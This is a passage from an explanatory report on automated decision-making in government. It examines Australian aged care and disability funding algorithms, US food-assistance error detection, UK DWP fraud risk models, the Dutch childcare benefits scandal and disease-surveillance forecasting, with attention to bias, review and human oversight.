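The Senate had already passed a bill requiring that the tool "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgement. By July 2026 the lower house had not passed it, and in late November a Senate committee was still asking for a change in the law, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The department has preferred narrower remedies. In August it introduced a way to edit assessments afterwards. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround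 as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reported that an expert criticised this as a workaround. On 6 October the department published information about the funding algorithm. The government expects to open a review process for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and has promised to publish an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year.

### Letting computers exercise discretion

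A bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) would go further than the aged care tool. The scheme funds support for about 775,000 disabled Australians and costs A$56 billion a year. In 2021 its managers proposed to score applicants' abilities and use the scores to assign each applicant one of 400 template budgets. Critics called this "robo-planning" and expected it to produce smaller and less suitable packages. The government shelved the plan that July.

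Australia's 2026 bill would allow computer systems to make "evaluative determinations". According to iTnews, the bill's explanatory memorandum defines these as determinations that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The bill would go further than New Zealand's government, which limited automation to decisions that need no discretion.

The definition addresses a real legal problem. Bednarz and Zalnieriute warn that an agency that automates a discretionary decision may fail to exercise the discretion lawfully, because nobody has considered the individual's circumstances. The bill could make the computer's result legally valid, but the computer would still lack the missing facts about the person's life. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, criticised the bill for automating judgements about people's most basic rights while making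 the resulting decisions harder to review.

The planned spending cuts make the issue more pressing. *Australia's Human Rights Commission Raises Concerns Over Labor's Disability Laws*, published by HeadTopics, reports that the government planned to cut projected spending by A$38 billion over four years, and that its modelling showed 240,000 people leaving the scheme from January 2028. Most of that would follow from narrower eligibility rules, which parliament is entitled to choose. Automation would make it easier to apply those rules quickly to hundreds of thousands of people, including people whose circumstances they fit poorly. The government wanted to pass the bill by the end of June 2026, but iTnews still described it as a bill in July.

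### Checking food assistance before payment

American states have been adopting a different arrangement, using AI to find payment errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 36 million people buy food. The federal government has traditionally paid for the benefits in full, but under a 2025 law most states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of the cost. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) reported that the national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 financial year and that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia had already invested in AI for this purpose. The errors include underpayments as well as overpayments, and most are unintentional.

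Each month, Nevada uses a machine learning model from the software company SAS (2026) to score the state's benefit decisions for the probability of an error and the money at stake. Caseworkers investigate the cases that look most urgent and decide whether anything is wrong. In the first two months they found $130,000 in monthly overpayments, according to the company. This is decision support, because the model helps choose which files a caseworker opens but does not change the payment. A false positive normally wastes a caseworker's time without affecting the family's income.

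In Michigan, the tool checks payments before the state issues them. A state official said in March 2026 that it had made 17,500 case reviews possible in three months. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that in about 1,500 of these reviews the tool caught more than $150,000 in potential errors, about $100 per case. Catching a mistake early is kinder than demanding the money back a year later, but if a review delays a correct payment, a family may have no money for groceries that week. The civil rights organisation American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked what safeguards prevent this and how well the tool handles complicated applications or applicants whose first language isn't English.

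None of these figures measures the tools' accuracy. Michigan's total covers potential errors, which staff may later reject, and Nevada's comes from the supplier. A fairer test would compare the flagged cases with an equal number that caseworkers picked at random, and also count the underpayments they corrected. In November 2026, Marketplace described the systems as untested, when states were already spending millions of dollars on them. Democratic lawmakers in Florida have questioned the state's plans for a similar review of recipients (WLRN, *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI*, 2026).

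The new penalties could also distort how states use the tools. The federal payment error rate covers households that receive benefits, and reviewers count wrongful refusals separately. A state could therefore lower its rate by demanding so many documents that people with irregular wages, whose cases are the hardest to get right, give up. Caseworkers would still make every decision, but they would be working towards a target that gives little weight to the families who dropped out.

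### Reviewing the rule, the result and the appeal

An agency should know whether its coded rules are lawful before it applies them to anyone. A lawyer has to identify the legal provision behind each rule, and do so again when the law changes. As Austaxpolicy reported, Australia's employment department released an independent review of whether the rules in the Targeted Compliance Framework could be traced to law and policy, but only after the unlawful cancellations. Robodebt would probably have failed the same check at the design stage, because no provision allowed an average to be used in place of fortnightly earnings.

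Lawful rules still produce bad results in unusual cases, so staff need some way to depart from them. Australia has long used a statistical model to sort jobseekers by their risk of long-term unemployment, and its caseworkers have had little scope to change the result. Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia use similar tools but leave caseworkers in control, according to Bednarz and Zalnieriute. That control matters because a model's errors can fall mainly on one group. A study of a machine-learning tool in Flanders found that it was 2.6 times more likely to wrongly classify foreign-born jobseekers as high risk. Refusing overrides does not necessarily remove discretion. Caseworkers in Ontario regained some through complicated workarounds in the welfare software, which are harder for managers to monitor than an open override with written reasons.

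The person affected needs reasons specific enough to dispute. If she is told "we recorded that you can shower without help", she can reply that she fell twice last month, but "the system assessed you at level 3" gives her nothing to dispute. If the system applies a fixed rule, the agency can also publish enough for an outsider to reproduce the result. The Commonwealth Ombudsman welcomed the aged care department's publication of its funding algorithm but was not yet sure that outside experts could reproduce results from it. Many agencies disclose far less. iTnews reported that when Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so. Explanations also achieve little if officials assume that the computer is right, which is why the Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) urges agencies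 to be willing to check automated decisions.

Even a successful appeal can come too late. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system, MiDAS, sent tens of thousands of people notices alleging that they had wrongly taken benefits. More than 1,000 of them declared bankruptcy because they could not pay the alleged debts, according to Michigan Public, and the state did not finalise a settlement until 2024. In aged care, one family complained to the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. A person with such a disease may need more care than they applied for by the time a reviewer corrects their priority.

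Governments can decide in advance who bears this cost. If the woman in the Robodebt example has to repay 100 dollars a fortnight while she appeals, and the appeal takes a year, she will have paid 2,600 dollars towards a debt that never existed. If the agency suspends recovery, it waits a year for money it may be owed, and a treasury can afford that delay far more easily than she can afford the repayments. It is harder to decide whether to keep paying a benefit during an appeal, because the money may be difficult to recover if the appeal fails, and some people would appeal just to keep the payments coming. An agency could limit that loss by deciding appeals quickly, which would also help people whose payments it had stopped by mistake.

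## Fraud detection: when a system picks whom to investigate

An agency that pays benefits to millions of people cannot re-examine every claim, so it has to choose which ones to check. Officials long relied on tip-offs, hunches and simple rules, but some agencies now use statistical models. A claimant selected for review may have to find years-old documents within two weeks or lose her income, even if everything she told the agency was true. Officials tend to present the models as a modest aid, though, because staff usually still make the decision about payment.

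### How a fraud model picks a claim

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who can't wait for their first payment may ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance, which they repay later. DWP used to see these applicants in person. In the first 18 months after it let them apply online, it received a suspected 100,000 fraudulent claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million, according to Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026). In 2021 DWP added a machine learning model to its checks.

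DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a model that the department trains on the outcomes of past requests for advances. For each new request, the model calculates a risk score, which is the probability of fraud. High-scoring requests go to an official, who examines the evidence and approves or refuses the payment. The official's decision can then become training data for the next version of the model.

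The number of staff usually determines the threshold. If 50 officials can each review ten requests a day, the threshold has to flag about 500 a day. If half of them leave, the threshold has to rise, and a request identical to one flagged as "high risk" in May may not be flagged in June.

The outcome in the training data is also an imperfect measure of fraud. DWP counts a referral as correct if the official refuses payment, so an honest applicant refused because she couldn't find the right document would count as a detected fraud. The next version of the model would then give people like her a higher score.

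### What 10,000 reviews find

Suppose an agency pays 100,000 claims, of which 5,000 are wrong, and has enough staff to review 10,000 claims. It can pick them at random or use a model that catches 40% of the wrong ones.

| | Random selection | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims found | 500 | 2,000 |
| Correct claimants reviewed | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Wrong claims missed | 4,500 | 3,000 |

For the same amount of work, the model finds four times as many errors as random selection would. But four out of five people it selects for review have made correct claims, and it misses most of the errors. A minister who praised the model and a campaigner who criticised it could therefore both cite accurate figures.

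These totals don't show how quickly the returns fall. Suppose staff start with the highest scores, and successive batches of 2,000 reviews find 800, 500, 350, 200 and 150 errors. In the last batch only 7.5% of the claims are wrong, hardly better than the 5% that random selection would find. If the agency stopped after 8,000 reviews, it would miss another 150 errors and spare 1,850 people a pointless check. An agency that sets its threshold by the number of staff never has to consider this trade-off, because it keeps reviewing until they run out of time.

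The objective also determines which errors a system is built to find. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives DWP's estimates that in 2025–26 it overpaid £6.8 billion because of suspected fraud, £2.0 billion because of claimants' honest mistakes and £1.1 billion because of officials' errors. People also missed out on an estimated £1.2 billion because of official errors and £3.7 billion because of their own. A model built to find only overpayments would miss these underpayments, which total £4.9 billion, even if the same records could reveal them.

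Some errors can be found without prediction. DWP overpaid £62 million because it failed to count claimants' income from other benefits, even though its own records already included that income.

### Stopping payment before the review

Even with the same model and reviewers, the harm to correct claimants is much greater if the agency stops payment before reviewing the claim. Suppose each claim in the example is worth £100 a week and a review takes six weeks. The 8,000 people with correct claims then go without £4.8 million between them. If the other 2,000 were receiving £40 a week too much, the agency avoids £480,000 of overpayments, some of which it could have recovered later. It withholds £10 from people with correct claims for every £1 it saves.

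Holding a payment makes more sense when the money could not be recovered later, as with an advance to a false identity. Even then, the length of the delay matters. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), gives a median delay of one day for advances that the model flagged and officials then approved. DWP used to suspend Universal Credit claims routinely while it investigated a flag. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that a senior official, Neil Couling, told MPs DWP had stopped this after "feedback from claimants and elected representatives".

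Simple data matching can do the same damage without machine learning. In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HMRC, compared child benefit records with travel records and suspended payments to parents who seemed to have left the country. Polish Express, citing The Guardian, reported that 17,048 of the 23,794 parents were entitled to the money. Just over 1,100 were not, and more than 5,500 cases were still open. Parents were entitled to the money in about 94% of the decided cases, and the figure would still be 72% if all the parents in the open cases were found not to be entitled.

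One parent had missed a flight because their child had an epileptic seizure at check-in. Another had gone abroad to collect a husband's remains, and the records did not show the return journey. As with the annual incomes in Robodebt, the records measured something slightly different from what determined entitlement. A letter sent before the suspension to ask where the family lived could have settled many of these cases.

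DWP has since begun another matching exercise, in which banks flag benefit recipients who may have too much in savings or have spent too long abroad. DWP accepts in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing". That is a better starting point, provided staff keep to it when they have thousands of flags to clear.

### The Medicare review panel

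Stopping payments is a central part of the American approach to health insurance fraud. Medicare, the federal programme for older and some disabled people, receives 4 to 5 million claims a day. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, has around 500 staff working on fraud. Jeneen Iwugo, the acting head of that work, said in FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has ‘longer leash’ to fight fraud now* that a system runs about 250 models a day to show staff where the risk is greatest.

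At the start of 2025 CMS set up what it calls a fraud war room. Lawyers, staff from the inspector general's office and others meet for three hours twice a week to review the highest-risk cases and decide at once which payments to stop. People judge only a tiny share of cases this way. At 15 minutes per case, the panel would get through 24 a week.

Iwugo credited the panel with saving almost $2 billion in less than a year. She also said CMS's anti-fraud spending returned about $14 for every dollar in 2024, but that was before the panel existed. Both figures are an official's own, and a stopped payment is not proof of fraud. It would help to know how many of the stopped payments CMS later had to make, especially because Iwugo says the agency now accepts legal risks it used to avoid.

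The recipients also differ. Medicare pays doctors, clinics and suppliers. A large supplier can survive a delayed payment and hire a lawyer, but a small clinic might not be able to. A family on child benefit usually has neither savings nor a lawyer.

Officials at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, want people to examine what the models flag. FedScoop's *Government needs more agency buy-in to fight fraud with tech, officials say* reported that the office's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, called the models' output indicators of fraud and said it was critically important that an expert investigator look at them. Experiments on human review are a better guide than officials' assurances to how often reviewers correct a wrong score.

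### How old suspicions return

Even an excellent reviewer sees only the cases that reach her, and a model trained on past investigations tends to select cases like those already investigated. Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, each with 10,000 claims, 500 of them wrong. Investigators have always distrusted the North. Last year they reviewed 600 claims there and found 30 errors, and reviewed 200 in the South and found 10.

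Wrong claims are equally common in both districts, but if a programmer treats every unreviewed claim as correct, the records make the North look three times as bad. The model then gives northern claims higher scores. The next year, all 800 reviews are of northern claims, and reviewers find 40 errors. The South has no recorded errors for that year, so the next version of the model widens the gap in scores.

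A more careful programmer would train the model only on claims that investigators had reviewed. In this example that solves the problem, because 5% of the reviewed claims were wrong in each district. But it works only if investigators picked claims in the same way and searched equally hard in both districts. If they opened a southern file only when something was obviously wrong, the South would look worse than it was. If they asked northerners for a year of bank statements and southerners for a month's, they would find more errors in the North.

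Random checks help because they produce evidence about people nobody suspected. Officials select some claims at random, whatever their score, ask the same questions about each, and don't tell the reviewers which claims came from the model. In the two districts, 500 random reviews each would find about 25 errors in the North and 25 in the South. Chance could easily change those counts to 20 and 30, so small samples can reliably detect only large differences.

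Adding random reviews would also only slightly reduce the number of errors found. The agency with 10,000 reviews could drop its 1,000 lowest-scoring ones, which find about 75 errors, and instead pick 1,000 at random from the claims it would otherwise ignore. These would find about 34 errors. The agency would find about 40 fewer errors a year, but it would learn what its model was missing.

DWP does both kinds of check. It sends staff advance requests that the model scored as high risk, mixed with a random sample of low-risk ones, and does not tell them the scores or that a model made the referrals. It also estimates fraud and error across the benefit system from a yearly sample, which included 3,998 Universal Credit claims in the latest round, according to DWP's *Background information and methodology note*. Neither check can correct for reviewers who treat a missing payslip as an oversight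 in one person and as fraud in another.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, biased selection and harsh penalties together ruined thousands of families. The tax administration, which pays childcare benefit, used a machine learning model to pick applications for closer checks. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the administration had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk. It judged this unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the administration had kept data on the dual nationality of 1.4 million people for longer than it needed to. In 2021 it fined the administration €2.75 million.

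A parliamentary committee examined the wider scandal in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020). Officials had reclaimed families' entire benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the childcare bill. The committee concluded that this had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned in January 2021.

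The model was only part of the cause. The debts were so large because of the all-or-nothing rule, which officials also applied to people whom no algorithm had selected. But the model and the rule made each other's effects worse. If two families had the same missing document and the administration checked only one, that family could have to repay everything while the other kept its money. Because selection was unequal, families were punished unequally even when officials applied the same rule to everyone they checked.

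### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew this history when it developed Smart Check, a model to pick which new welfare applications its staff should investigate. Guo, Geiger and Braun described the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), published by MIT Technology Review. The developers chose a type of machine learning whose calculations people can follow. They used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, and left out nationality, age and gender. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

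In tests, the first version still wrongly flagged migrants and people without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers then changed how much weight each past case had in training, and the gap shrank. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city dropped the project that year, after spending about €500,000 on it and a further €35,000 on an outside consultancy.

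The pilot covered only three months of applications, so some of the reversal may have been chance. The city could have found out only by running the model on more applicants, and it had little reason to do so when the model had shown no gain in accuracy. The correction had looked successful on old data, so the pilot is a good argument for testing on live cases before full use.

### Auditing a risk score

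DWP kept using its advances model despite similar findings. An internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In July 2025 the department published a fuller assessment covering the year to March 2025. It compared how likely the model was to refer people in different groups, and how likely staff were to refuse payment after a referral. A figure of 2 means the group was twice as likely as the comparison group to be referred or refused.

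| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

To see what the first row means, suppose the model flags 100 of every 10,000 UK nationals and staff refuse 20 of them. It would then flag 227 of every 10,000 non-UK nationals, and staff would refuse 44. Flags are about equally reliable in both groups, which is one reasonable definition of fairness. But 183 non-UK nationals would be checked and not refused, compared with 80 UK nationals. If fraud really is more common in one group's requests, an agency can equalise both the reliability of flags and the rate of these unnecessary checks only by missing a larger share of the fraud in that group. Deciding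 which of these matters most is as much a political question as a statistical one.

The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are harder to defend, because the model flagged them more often and was right about them less often. DWP conceded that the evidence "suggests the model is not working as effectively as we would expect", and promised to retrain it. The department still saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination, mainly because an official makes the final decision and the delay is short.

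People who reported an illness were less likely to be referred, so this model's figures for that year do not support critics' claim that DWP's tools over-select disabled people. However, an illness reported on a claim form is not the same as a disability in law.

A model can treat nationalities differently even without data on nationality. The IMA (2026), a public body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, examined classified information about the model, and DWP satisfied it that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor. Yet the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often. Other facts can stand in for nationality. For instance, someone who arrived last year may have a short work record and only one previous address. Agencies therefore still need to measure a model's results after removing sensitive data.

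DWP did not test for differences by race, sex or disability, because fewer than 70% of the people the model flagged had answered the department's optional equality questions. According to Trendall, Amnesty International told MPs that DWP might have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

The department's claims about effectiveness need similar care. It found the model 2.9 times as good at identifying fraud as a comparison sample, which it described as combining low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half of each, the ratio could not exceed two, because even with no fraud in the low-risk half, the sample's fraud rate would be half that of the high-risk group. DWP presumably weighted the sample, but outsiders cannot check the figure without knowing how.

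A high ratio also does not mean large savings. DWP's top official told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. Estimated fraud and error on advances fell to between zero and £60 million a year, but most of the fall came from other controls. DWP has not published the model's cost.

### The trial on Universal Credit reviews

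In November 2026 it emerged that DWP was testing machine learning on a much larger group, people already receiving Universal Credit. DWP re-examines their claims through its Targeted Case Review programme. In December 2024 the responsible minister, Western, had told parliament that DWP did not use algorithmic risk scores to select these cases (*Universal Credit*, 2024). DWP did use automation and data matching to find some of them, according to *DWP’s Targeted Case Review* by CPAG, a charity that campaigns against child poverty.

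In the trial, the model helps choose which claims to review, and staff decide whether to change or end a payment. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that DWP's new top official, Sarah Healey, had promised to apply existing safeguards and consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. DWP has published fairness results for the advances model, but not for this one. Big Brother Watch (*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*) obtained internal documents that also showed disparities in several other pilot tools.

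A spokesperson said the reviews had already saved taxpayers £1.7 billion. This figure covers the whole programme, so it doesn't measure the model's contribution. It also probably includes money that DWP has not yet saved. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) explains that the department adds past overpayments to an estimate of future ones, based on how long each error would have continued. By March 2025 this total was £1,168 million, but only £581 million had affected public finances. If a claimant would have reported her new job the following month anyway, the true saving is smaller than the estimate.

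Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab object that only 21% of reviews find errors, and DWP's own figures agree. By March 2025 staff had completed 1,149,940 reviews. They found errors, including underpayments, in 243,600 of them and nothing wrong in the other 906,000 or so. The share with errors fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in the third, while the number of reviews rose from 24,180 to 923,630 a year. One would expect this if an agency reviewed its most suspicious cases first, although errors in Universal Credit were also becoming less common.

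A better model could reduce the burden considerably. If 30% of the reviews in 2024–25 had found an error instead of 20%, DWP could have found the same 187,800 incorrect claims with about 298,000 fewer reviews. But DWP has hired thousands of reviewers and aims to save £13.6 billion by March 2030, so it may well do the same number of reviews and look for more errors. As with the American food assistance tools, a fair comparison is needed to show that the model helps. Here, that means comparing it with DWP's existing way of picking claims.

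The burden on people with correct claims is real but hard to measure. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów* reports that they have 14 days to send evidence and may have to search for documents that are years old. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the programme, drew on interviews with 22 claimants, enough to identify problems but not to show how common they are. One disabled woman with a known history of suicidal thoughts said that repeated reviews had "destroyed" her life, according to Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026).

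### Oversight of the selection

DWP's advances model automates some decisions. DWP maintains that it does not, because an official decides every request that the model flags. This means that no refusal is automated, but DWP approves other requests automatically, so many applicants get a result without anybody deciding their case, though few people would complain about a quick approval.

Selecting someone for review is also a decision, because it determines who has to prove their entitlement again. Claimants can appeal if DWP then cuts their payment, but the department has no separate procedure for challenging the model's part in it. In the European Union, the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores might cover a fraud score if staff almost always acted on it. The argument for applying the ruling is stronger where a flag suspends payment than where payment continues and a reviewer looks at the evidence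 afresh.

Agencies could protect people without waiting for a court to settle this. The Administrative Fairness Lab wants DWP to explain the reasons for a review, ask for fewer documents and review each person at most once a year. A strict yearly limit might let some fraudsters stop worrying about another review for a year after passing one, so an exception for specific new evidence would be sensible.

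DWP largely audits itself for unequal treatment. MPs have asked it to share its fairness results "in confidence if necessary", according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. The IMA saw confidential material, but it monitors citizens' rights after Brexit, not age or disability, and nobody outside can check its conclusion. An auditor with access to the model and the freedom to publish results for every group would be more convincing. The auditor could also survey a random sample of claimants itself, since people may be reluctant to tell a fraud department their ethnicity.

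DWP has a reasonable argument for keeping some details secret. If fraudsters knew that a newly opened bank account raised the score, they would use an old one. But Trendall found that DWP withheld 17 fields of its transparency record on these grounds, including how often it uses the model. Publishing the number of people flagged and the share flagged wrongly would hardly help anyone write a false claim, and it would show whether the model was worth its cost. Freedom of information law lets people challenge a refusal to disclose, but Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, points out that they have no equivalent way to challenge gaps in a transparency record.

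Keeping the model secret also protects less against fraud than it seems to. DWP lets people reapply after it refuses them an advance, so an organised gang can vary its applications and see which ones succeed. An honest applicant may apply only once, and if DWP refuses her, she won't know that a model flagged her.

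## Disease tracking: when a system warns and officials act

A disease-tracking system usually warns about a town, a region or a country, whereas a fraud score flags a single claimant. Officials then decide whether to send investigators, free up hospital beds or wait. The warnings come from three tasks that people often treat as one, although each needs different data and a different test of quality.

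| Task | What goes in | What comes out | How to score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting signals | News, social media, radio, official notices | Reports that might mean an outbreak | Share of real outbreaks found, share of signals that were false, days gained over official reporting |
| Estimating present cases | Incomplete recent counts, and how late reports usually arrive | The likely number of cases now, or their growth rate, with a range | Comparison with the complete counts weeks later |
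| Forecasting | Past counts, sometimes with other data such as internet searches | Probabilities for cases or hospital admissions in the coming weeks | Distance between the forecast range and the eventual count |

Skill at one of these tasks is weak evidence of skill at another. Software that scans newspapers might find five unexplained deaths in a mining town without showing how many people are ill, and a flu forecast can't detect a disease whose cases nobody counts.

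### From a news report to an alert

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a platform that uses AI to scan thousands of public sources every day for signals of health threats. WHO released the current version, 2.0, in September 2025. The EIOS newsletter reported that WHO developed it with the European Commission's research centre and the company Adappt.ai, and that it added new data sources and a multilingual interface. EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security* put the number of countries using the platform at more than 110. By October 2026, more than 125 countries and 30 organisations used it, according to WAM's *WHO Pandemic Hub sets ambitious goal to detect new outbreaks* (2026). This growth suggests that health agencies find the platform worth having, but the number of users doesn't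 measure how many outbreaks it misses or how many of its signals are false.

WHO wants every country to be able by 2030 to detect and understand a new threat within 24 hours of its appearance. Progress will be hard to measure, because investigators often don't work out when an outbreak began until weeks later.

EIOS supplies signals, and people decide which ones warrant an alert. Analysts at WHO or in a health ministry read the articles that look relevant and discard most of them, for example because they repeat last month's news or use the word "epidemic" to describe car theft. If a report still looks worrying, staff search for a second source and contact local health officials. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, WHO can ask a government to verify a report, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. Experts then assess how severe the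 disease is, how easily it spreads and whether local hospitals can cope, and WHO decides whom to inform. In the most serious cases, WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an international emergency after hearing from a committee of outside experts.

EIOS is therefore decision support only for the articles that analysts see. As with the ranking of households for emergency housing, nobody judges the articles that the software leaves out unless staff also read a random sample of them.

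Boston University's BEACON programme works in a similar way. AI searches sources such as regional newspapers, radio and social media, and trained staff verify the signals before BEACON shares them. It reported more than a thousand outbreaks in its first year, according to Boston 25 News' *‘Translates into lives saved’* (2026). To judge whether BEACON gives earlier warning, one would also need to know how many of these outbreaks had already appeared in official reports.

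Some researchers want software to do more of this work. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes a platform in which a language model assesses evidence, a pool of statistical and machine learning models makes forecasts, and the system writes a report. In the developers' case study of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection that people usually catch from contaminated food, the forecasts detected the rise in cases before the official outbreak notice. But the developers already knew this outbreak had happened. A system that predicted an outbreak every week would pass the same test, so the developers also need to run the platform over hundreds of weeks without an outbreak and count its false alarms.

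### Estimating how many people are ill now

Official counts are always a little out of date because laboratories need time to test samples and hospitals need time to file reports. Statisticians estimate the full count with a nowcast, which depends on knowing how late the reports are. Suppose a health ministry has received 60 reports of measles for last week, and usually 60% of reports arrive by this point. Its best estimate is 100 cases. But if a public holiday delayed the laboratories and only 40% have arrived, the true number is 150.

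Between May and October 2025, modellers in New Zealand sent health officials weekly estimates of the current trend and growth rate of COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), with forecasts for the next 28 days. They later compared these estimates and forecasts with the complete data. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) concludes that the real-time analyses performed reasonably well. The modellers had national data only for COVID-19. Their data on influenza and RSV came from a group of selected hospitals, so they could have missed an outbreak far from those hospitals.

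Google tried to avoid the delay altogether with Flu Trends, a service launched in 2008 that estimated flu levels from what people typed into its search engine. It missed the spring 2009 pandemic, later overestimated flu repeatedly, and closed in August 2015, according to Tom's Hardware's *Much maligned Google Flu Trends service gets an AI reboot*. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues explained the errors in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014). Google had looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched just 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms matched by coincidence, including searches about high school basketball, which Americans play in winter. Google removed the obvious ones, but the model was still partly detecting winter, so it was poorly suited to detecting flu in spring. Google also kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting further searches,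 which altered what people typed even when flu levels stayed the same.

Search data can still be useful alongside official counts. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026) combined the two with machine learning to predict when outbreaks would start, because American surveillance runs one to two weeks behind. The official counts give such a system a regular check, which Flu Trends lacked, on whether searches still follow the disease.

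### How the forecast hubs work

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, has run a flu forecasting challenge called FluSight since 2013. Each week of the flu season, teams from universities, companies and government predict hospital admissions for the current week and up to three weeks ahead. CDC combines their submissions into one forecast, known as an ensemble. A similar project covers COVID-19, and CDC recently added one for RSV.

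The teams submit ranges as well as single numbers, and the scoring has to reward ranges that are narrow but do not overstate certainty. For a 90% range, the penalty is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, so lower scores are better. If one team forecasts 100 to 200 admissions, another forecasts 80 to 240, and hospitals admit 150 people, the first team scores 100 and the second 160. If hospitals admit 220, the first team scores 500 and the second still scores 160. The weighted interval score, the hubs' main measure, averages such penalties over several ranges and adds the error of the middle forecast.

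Coverage, a separate measure, is the share of outcomes that fall inside a team's ranges. Many teams are too confident. Delphi's *season summary 2025*, written by a group that also competes, found that most flu models' 95% ranges contained fewer than 95% of the outcomes in 2024–25.

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten seasons and found that no type of model was consistently the best, while CDC's ensemble, which combines the models' forecasts, ranked among the best every year. The ensemble does well because the models' errors partly cancel. If 100 people go to hospital and two models forecast 130 and 80, their average is 105, which is closer than either. But if both forecasts are too high, at 130 and 120, their average of 125 is less accurate than the second forecast alone.

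An ensemble gains more when its members' errors are less similar. For *n* unbiased models with equally large errors, the variance of the average's error is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*), where σ² is the error variance of one model and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. If each model is typically wrong by 20 admissions and the errors are independent, averaging ten models reduces the typical error to about 6. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to about 15, and adding a thousand more models would reduce it only to about 14. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) therefore argues for prioritizing independence. A slightly worse model that makes different mistakes can be more useful to the hub than another copy of the best one.

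An individual model sometimes forecasts better than the ensemble. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) notes that this is more likely when the ensemble has few members. In Delphi's comparison for 2024–25, one flu model had an average error of 187 admissions against the ensemble's 197, although the COVID-19 ensemble beat every individual model. It is hard to know in advance which model will do best, and a health department that chose by the previous season's results could reject a model just before it did well. Influpaint, which uses the kind of generative AI that makes images, ranked 24th of 27 in the 2023–24 flu season, and its 90% ranges contained only 72% of the outcomes. A year later it was among the top models, according to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026).

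The forecasts are least reliable when officials need them most. In CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, coverage was lowest at the end of December, when admissions peaked. The ensemble forecast of 11 February 2026 put national flu admissions for the last week of the month between 4,100 and 24,000. A hospital could hardly plan its staffing around a range whose upper end is nearly six times its lower end, though the forecast did indicate that admissions would probably fall. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) warned that such forecasts may miss rapid changes and had already been less accurate during them that season.

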